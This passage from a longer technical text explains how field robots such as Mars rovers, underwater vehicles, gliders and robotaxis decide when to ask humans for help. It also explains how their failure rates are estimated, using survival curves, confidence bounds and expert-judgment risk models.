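Perseverance's robotic operations team has already lost a lot of experience for other reasons. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 members left, which Maimone and colleagues put at 53.2% of the team. Nine left because of layoffs and budget cuts, and four because of a change in remote work rules. Because of further cuts, the project replaced only 40% of those who left. The rover continued to set driving records, so there is no evidence that the departures have made it less safe. But recovering a rover from a strange fault depends partly on people who remember how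 earlier ones were solved, and reliability figures don't measure that experience.

### When a robot should ask for help

A robot can avoid some of these problems by involving people only when it needs them. Suppose that its own choice would be wrong with probability p, that a person's answer would be wrong with probability h, and that a wrong choice costs L. If asking costs c, it is worthwhile on average when

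(p − h) L > c

Asking a person for help might take a Mars rover a day. If a wrong move could trap the rover and lose 1,000 days of work, it should ask whenever the answer would lower the risk by more than one in 1,000. For a robot with a live link, asking might take 30 seconds and repairing a mistake an hour, so the threshold is 30/3,600, or one in 120. The rover should therefore ask at a much lower risk, even though its answer takes far longer to arrive. But if a mistake would waste at most a day, asking never saves the rover time.

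Perseverance follows a crude version of this rule by stopping and waiting for people when its software finds no safe path. Verma and colleagues record most of these stops as normal because the rover has avoided an obstacle that nobody knew about.

The formula also shows when asking is useless. An AUV under an ice shelf has nobody to ask, and a helicopter in flight can't wait for a reply. A person may also know no more than the robot does, so that h is as large as p. At Summerland Trail the planners had expected an easy climb, so they would presumably have said yes if the rover had asked them beforehand whether the slope was safe.

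The hardest quantity to estimate is p, because a robot in a new place may give no sign of uncertainty when it is wrong. Allen Ren, Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues at Princeton and Google addressed this in 2023 with KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. If someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the model lists possible actions and gives each a probability. KnowNo discards every action below a threshold. The robot carries out the remaining action if there is only one, and asks for help if there are several.

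The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which the failure detectors described earlier also use. The researchers collected 400 example situations with known correct answers and recorded the probability the model gave the correct action in each. For a target success rate of 85%, they set the threshold so that the correct action passes in 341 of the 400. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal one 0.4, both pass and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.1, only the plastic bowl passes, and the robot goes ahead with it.

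In simulation and on real robot arms, KnowNo reached its target success rates with 10 to 24% less human help than the methods it was compared with. Language models have improved greatly since then, but the threshold for asking for help can be recalculated for any of them. The tests were done on tabletops and in kitchens, where the main uncertainty was what a person meant. On a glacier, the uncertainty is more often about how the ground will behave, and a robot would need hundreds of examples from similar ground to set its threshold.

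KnowNo also adds the choice "an option not listed" to every list. This lets the robot ask for help when none of the options it generated is right, provided that the model gives the added choice enough probability to pass the threshold.

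## How often field robots fail

Whether a robot should enter a dangerous place, turn back or ask for help depends on how likely it is to fail. Engineers estimate this from records of earlier missions, but few of those records come from the places where a failure would be most serious.

### Rates, survival curves and the rule of three

The simplest measure is a failure rate, the number of failures divided by the hours worked or the distance travelled. Brito and Griffiths, in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, count 67 faults in 2,184 kilometres of missions by the British AUV Autosub3:

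67 / 2,184 = 0.031 faults per kilometre, or one every 33 kilometres

If the fault rate λ is constant, the chance of covering a distance r without a fault is e^(−λr), or about 16% for a 60-kilometre run. But the rate doesn't measure how serious the faults are or how severely the engineers were testing the vehicle. Autosub3's predecessor, Autosub2, had fewer faults, about one every 42 kilometres. Brito and Griffiths find Autosub3's higher rate unsurprising, because most of its campaigns were severe tests meant to improve its reliability.

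A survival curve gives the probability S(r) that a vehicle gets as far as distance r without being lost. The standard way to estimate it is the Kaplan-Meier method:

S(r) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), multiplied over every distance rᵢ up to r at which a loss occurred

Here dᵢ is the number of vehicles lost at distance rᵢ, and nᵢ is the number of missions that got that far. Suppose three missions return safely after 10, 30 and 60 kilometres, and two end in losses at 20 and 40 kilometres. Four missions reached 20 kilometres and one of them ended there, so S falls to 3/4. Two reached 40 kilometres and one ended there, so S falls to 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%. The simple return rate of three in five, or 60%, would be much too high an estimate for a 50-kilometre mission because it counts the 10-kilometre run as a full success.

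If nothing has failed yet, the record can still set an upper limit on the failure rate. When each run fails with probability p, n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give such a result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In 2007, Griffiths and Trembanis believed that none of the roughly 150 AUVs built by the company Hydroid had been lost. (One had gone missing for ten months, but turned up essentially intact.) The upper limit is 3/150, so with 95% confidence no more than 2% of such vehicles would be lost in similar use. To show that a failure rate is below 1%, engineers need about 300 runs without a failure.

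The limit applies only to similar vehicles in similar use. Griffiths and Trembanis also report that eight of the first ten Seagliders (a type of underwater glider) were lost, but only two of the next twelve. The average loss rate for all 22 would have been too low for the early vehicles and too high for the later ones.

### The record of 445 Sentry dives

The deep-sea AUV Sentry has one of the best records of any field robot. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (2026), Thierauf and Scheutz analysed reports on 445 of its dives, covering about 5,400 hours and more than 12,000 kilometres. Nothing went wrong on 253 dives. Failure events occurred on the other 192 (43.1%). Of these, 168 departed from the plan but were completed, and the vehicle aborted the remaining 24, a mission failure rate of 5.4% across all dives.

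With p = 24/445, n = 445 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval for the abort rate is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

which runs from 3.7% to 7.9%. For failure events, the same formula gives 39% to 48%. These intervals assume that the dives are independent. One worn part can affect several dives on the same cruise, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

A failure event can be minor. On dive 510, a methane sensor attached to the vehicle's recovery hook caused so much uneven drag that Sentry drifted off its survey lines at speeds above 0.6 metres per second. It still surveyed every planned altitude and came back on time. Thierauf and Scheutz say that the vehicle's own software or its operators often resolved such problems, so the 95% completion rate reflects the combined performance of the robot and its team.

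The researchers used a script to extract the operators' written account of each dive from the reports, then had GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 answer a series of questions about it. The questions covered whether the mission had succeeded and, if something had gone wrong, the cause (hardware, software, environment or human error) and the effect (an abort, a deviation or a gradual loss of condition). The two models fully agreed on 264 of 387 categorisations (68%), and the researchers decided the other 123 themselves.

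Where the models disagreed about a dive's outcome, GPT-4o had called it a failure and Claude a success despite a problem. The researchers counted these dives as failure events, so the 43% figure depends on a broad definition of failure, whereas an abort is much easier to recognise. People reviewed the cases where the models disagreed, so mistakes both models made could have gone unnoticed.

The study is less informative about why Sentry fails. According to the text, hardware failures were the most common, but no single type of cause accounted for a majority. The text cites a table for the distribution of causes, but the published table lists only outcomes, so readers cannot tell how many of the 192 failure events came from unfamiliar surroundings and how many from ordinary wear.

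### Ground robots and gliders

Older figures for ground robots are much worse. In 2005, Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy reviewed ten studies of robots used in search and rescue or tested by the US military. The average time between failures in the field was 6 to 20 hours. In one study, half the failures were in the parts that move the robot or handle objects. In another, 54% were in the control system. Common causes included platforms designed for a narrow range of conditions. These robots are more than twenty years old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

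Underwater gliders stay at sea for weeks or months, moving forward as they slowly sink and rise. Brito, Smeed and Griffiths (2014), in *Analysis of causation of loss of communication with marine autonomous systems*, report results from 205 glider missions by 12 European institutes. A technical failure would end a 30-day mission early with a probability of 0.59 for a shallow-water glider, and a 90-day mission with a probability of 0.5 for a deep-water one. If the failure rate is constant, it follows from

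λ = −ln(1 − P) / T

where P is the probability of an early end and T the length of the mission. That gives one early end every 34 days for shallow gliders and every 130 days for deep ones.

| Robot | What was counted | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ground robots, up to 2005 | Failures | 6 to 20 hours |
| Autosub2 | Faults | 7 hours |
| Autosub3, up to 2008 | Faults | 5.4 hours |
| Sentry | Dives with a failure event | 28 hours |
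| Sentry | Aborted dives | 225 hours |
| Shallow gliders | Missions ended early | 34 days |
| Deep gliders | Missions ended early | 130 days |

Each record in the table counts something different, so the rows are not a ranking. Sentry's two rows, for example, describe the same dives but differ by a factor of eight.

The cause of a failure can remain uncertain even after a formal investigation. In October 2011, a Seaglider monitoring an underwater eruption off the Canary Islands stopped communicating the day after its launch, about three and a half hours after its dive depth was increased to 1,000 metres. It had had communication problems in July and on the day before launch. An expert panel considered a modem failure the most likely explanation, but gave it a probability of only 0.46.

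### Estimating the risk to Autosub3

After losing Autosub2, the British team wanted to know the risk before sending Autosub3 under the ice shelf of Pine Island Glacier. Failure counts were little help because only two AUVs had ever tried such missions, and both had been lost. Autosub3 had a long list of faults, but they had all occurred in open water.

*Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis, 2008) describes how ten outside experts assessed how serious each of the 63 faults would have been in four environments: open water, coastal water, sea ice and ice shelves. Eight of them directly estimated the probability that each fault would lead to the loss of the vehicle, and their answers formed the risk model. The other two answered a differently worded questionnaire.

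The experts also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers used these ratings as weights w to average the probabilities p:

P = Σ wⱼpⱼ / Σ wⱼ, summed over the experts

The median result for a fault was 1.8% in open water, 2.1% near the coast, 8.8% under sea ice and 17% under an ice shelf. The faults were the same in each setting, so the surroundings alone caused the nearly tenfold increase from open water to an ice shelf.

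The experts often disagreed. In one fault, Autosub3 failed to home in on its ship and headed off in an uncontrolled direction. The experts' estimates of the chance that this would lead to a loss under an ice shelf ranged from 1% to 90%. The weighted average was 48%, but a logarithmic average, another standard method, gave 24%. The researchers rejected the logarithmic method because a single estimate of zero makes the average zero, which would have happened for 35 of the 63 faults in open water.

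Some disagreements were misunderstandings. Engineers had found a loose rudder before launch and fixed it, for example, but two experts assumed that it had gone unnoticed. Others reflected different attitudes to risk, so the researchers divided the experts into optimists and pessimists and calculated a survival curve for each group. They adapted the Kaplan-Meier formula by replacing each certain loss with the probability P(eᵢ) that fault i would cause one:

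S(r) = Π (1 − P(eᵢ)/nᵢ)

In the five-mission example above, a fault at 20 kilometres with a 40% chance of causing a loss would lower S to 1 − 0.4/4, or 90%, instead of 75%.

The team applied the curves to four possible sets of missions. The table compares the predictions with the risk that the vehicle's owner, the director of the National Oceanography Centre, was willing to accept:

| Missions under the ice shelf | Accepted risk of loss | Optimists' prediction | Pessimists' prediction | Monitoring distance |
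|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of 60 km | 10% | 26% | 56% | 28 km |
| Three of 60 km, reached through sea ice | 17% | 40% | 81% | 33 km |
| Three of 60 km and three of 120 km | 20% | 53% | 86% | 43 km |
| Three of 60 km and three of 120 km, reached through sea ice | 23% | 64% | 96% | 48 km |

All the predictions were far above the accepted risk. But the optimists' curve fell by about 10 percentage points over the first 30 kilometres and only 2 over the next 70, which suggested a remedy. If Autosub3 covered the first stretch where the team could still recover it, many faults would appear before it went under the ice. The chance of reaching distance x for a vehicle that has already reached y is

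S(x) / S(y)

If a vehicle had a 90% chance of surviving 30 kilometres and an 88% chance of surviving 100, one that had survived the first 30 would have a 98% chance of surviving the next 70. The team also redesigned an actuator that had failed, then chose the monitoring distances in the table to bring the predicted risk down to the accepted level.

The resulting 10 to 23% warrants caution because the calculation used only the optimists' curve. For ice shelves, that curve came from the answers of just two of the eight experts.

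When the ship arrived in January 2009, there was no sea ice, and the team followed the third plan. The first three missions went well. On the fourth, Autosub3 hit the ice about 55 kilometres in and was damaged, but returned to open water. Three of the centre's experts estimated that such an incident had a 58% chance of causing a loss. The vehicle had also detected a ridge about 300 metres high on the seabed, and the scientists wanted two more missions to study it.

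The team added the collision to its model and estimated a risk of about 5% for each extra mission, or 9% for the two together. The director approved both missions, and both succeeded. However, the published curve gives 9% only if each mission's 100 kilometres include the 48 kilometres of monitoring. If the vehicle covered 48 kilometres in open water and then another 100 under the ice, the curve would give about 8% per mission and 15% for both.

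Autosub3's safe return is weak evidence that the estimate was accurate, since a vehicle with a 50% risk of loss over the campaign would also return half the time. Autosub3 travelled 510 kilometres under the ice without being lost, which by the rule of three rules out only loss rates above about 0.6% per kilometre. At that rate, a 100-kilometre mission would still have a 44% chance of loss.

The collision also showed that the method can miss dangers specific to a new environment. The experts judged what known faults would do in a new place, but those faults came from operating in open water and did not include a collision with ice. Monitoring the vehicle in open water could not have revealed that danger either.

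### Why averages mislead in new conditions

An average failure rate depends on where a robot has worked. If a share wₖ of its distance is on ground of type k, where its failure rate is λₖ, the overall rate is

λ = Σ wₖλₖ

Suppose a rover fails once every 1,000 kilometres on firm ground and once every 10 on loose sand. It would fail about once every 170 kilometres at a site with 95% firm ground and 5% loose sand, but about once every 20 at a site that is half sand. Perseverance's visual odometry succeeded 99.83% of the time over the whole mission, but its failures were concentrated on one bland stretch of terrain.

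Driverless cars have by far the most data, but they are an easier case than field robots because they work on roads built for cars. According to Waymo's figures, reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. But on 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway. On 11 November, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing this incident and another in which a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic.

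Waymo's crash rate can be low and the regulator's concern still justified. Waymo had offered freeway rides in California only since November 2025, so most of its experience probably came from other roads. The company says the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so a count of injury crashes would not include them. Similar incidents in May had led to restrictions and corrective measures, yet the cars kept entering construction zones. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so a somewhat different system may have driven many of the recorded miles.

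An independent study shows how much the average can vary from place to place. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, compared 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same four cities. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) breaks down the difference by city:

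| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |

The Austin figure comes from a small sample, so it is not good evidence that Waymo drives worse there. But the 68% average would have been a poor forecast for San Francisco, where the sample was larger. The data also cover only four American cities, which differ from each other far less than the floor of a Martian crater differs from its rim.

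### Taking a failure rate to an unfamiliar place

If engineers know a robot's failure rate on each type of ground, they can sometimes predict its average failure rate at a new site by weighting each rate by the estimated share of that ground there. This works for the rover in the example as long as sand at the new site behaves like sand at the old one. A similar assumption failed at Summerland Trail, even though the ground looked familiar.

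Expert judgment can partly make up for missing data where failures are too rare to count for each environment. *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* starts from experts' estimates for Autosub3 under one kind of sea ice, covering half the surface, and adjusts the risk from each fault for the ice's thickness and extent and for how well the support ship can break it. In an example from Greenland, where the ice cover was mostly light, the median risk fell from the 3–10% range to 1–3%. In another from the Amundsen Sea, where ice covered the whole surface and was mostly 2 metres thick, the 95th percentile of the risk rose from the 3–10% range to 20–30%.

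Adapting an estimate from one environment to another is better than applying one figure everywhere, but the two environments have to be similar. According to the paper, estimates for open water would be an inappropriate starting point for a rocky coast or a mid-ocean ridge. Its tests checked only that the model behaved as experts would expect, for instance that thicker ice never lowered the risk. They did not compare the model's predictions with actual losses, of which there are very few.

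None of these methods can give a failure rate for conditions that a robot has never met and no expert has considered. The number of runs in those conditions, n, is zero, so 3/n sets no upper limit. Even after ten runs at the new site without a failure, the chance of failure on the next could still be as high as 26%.
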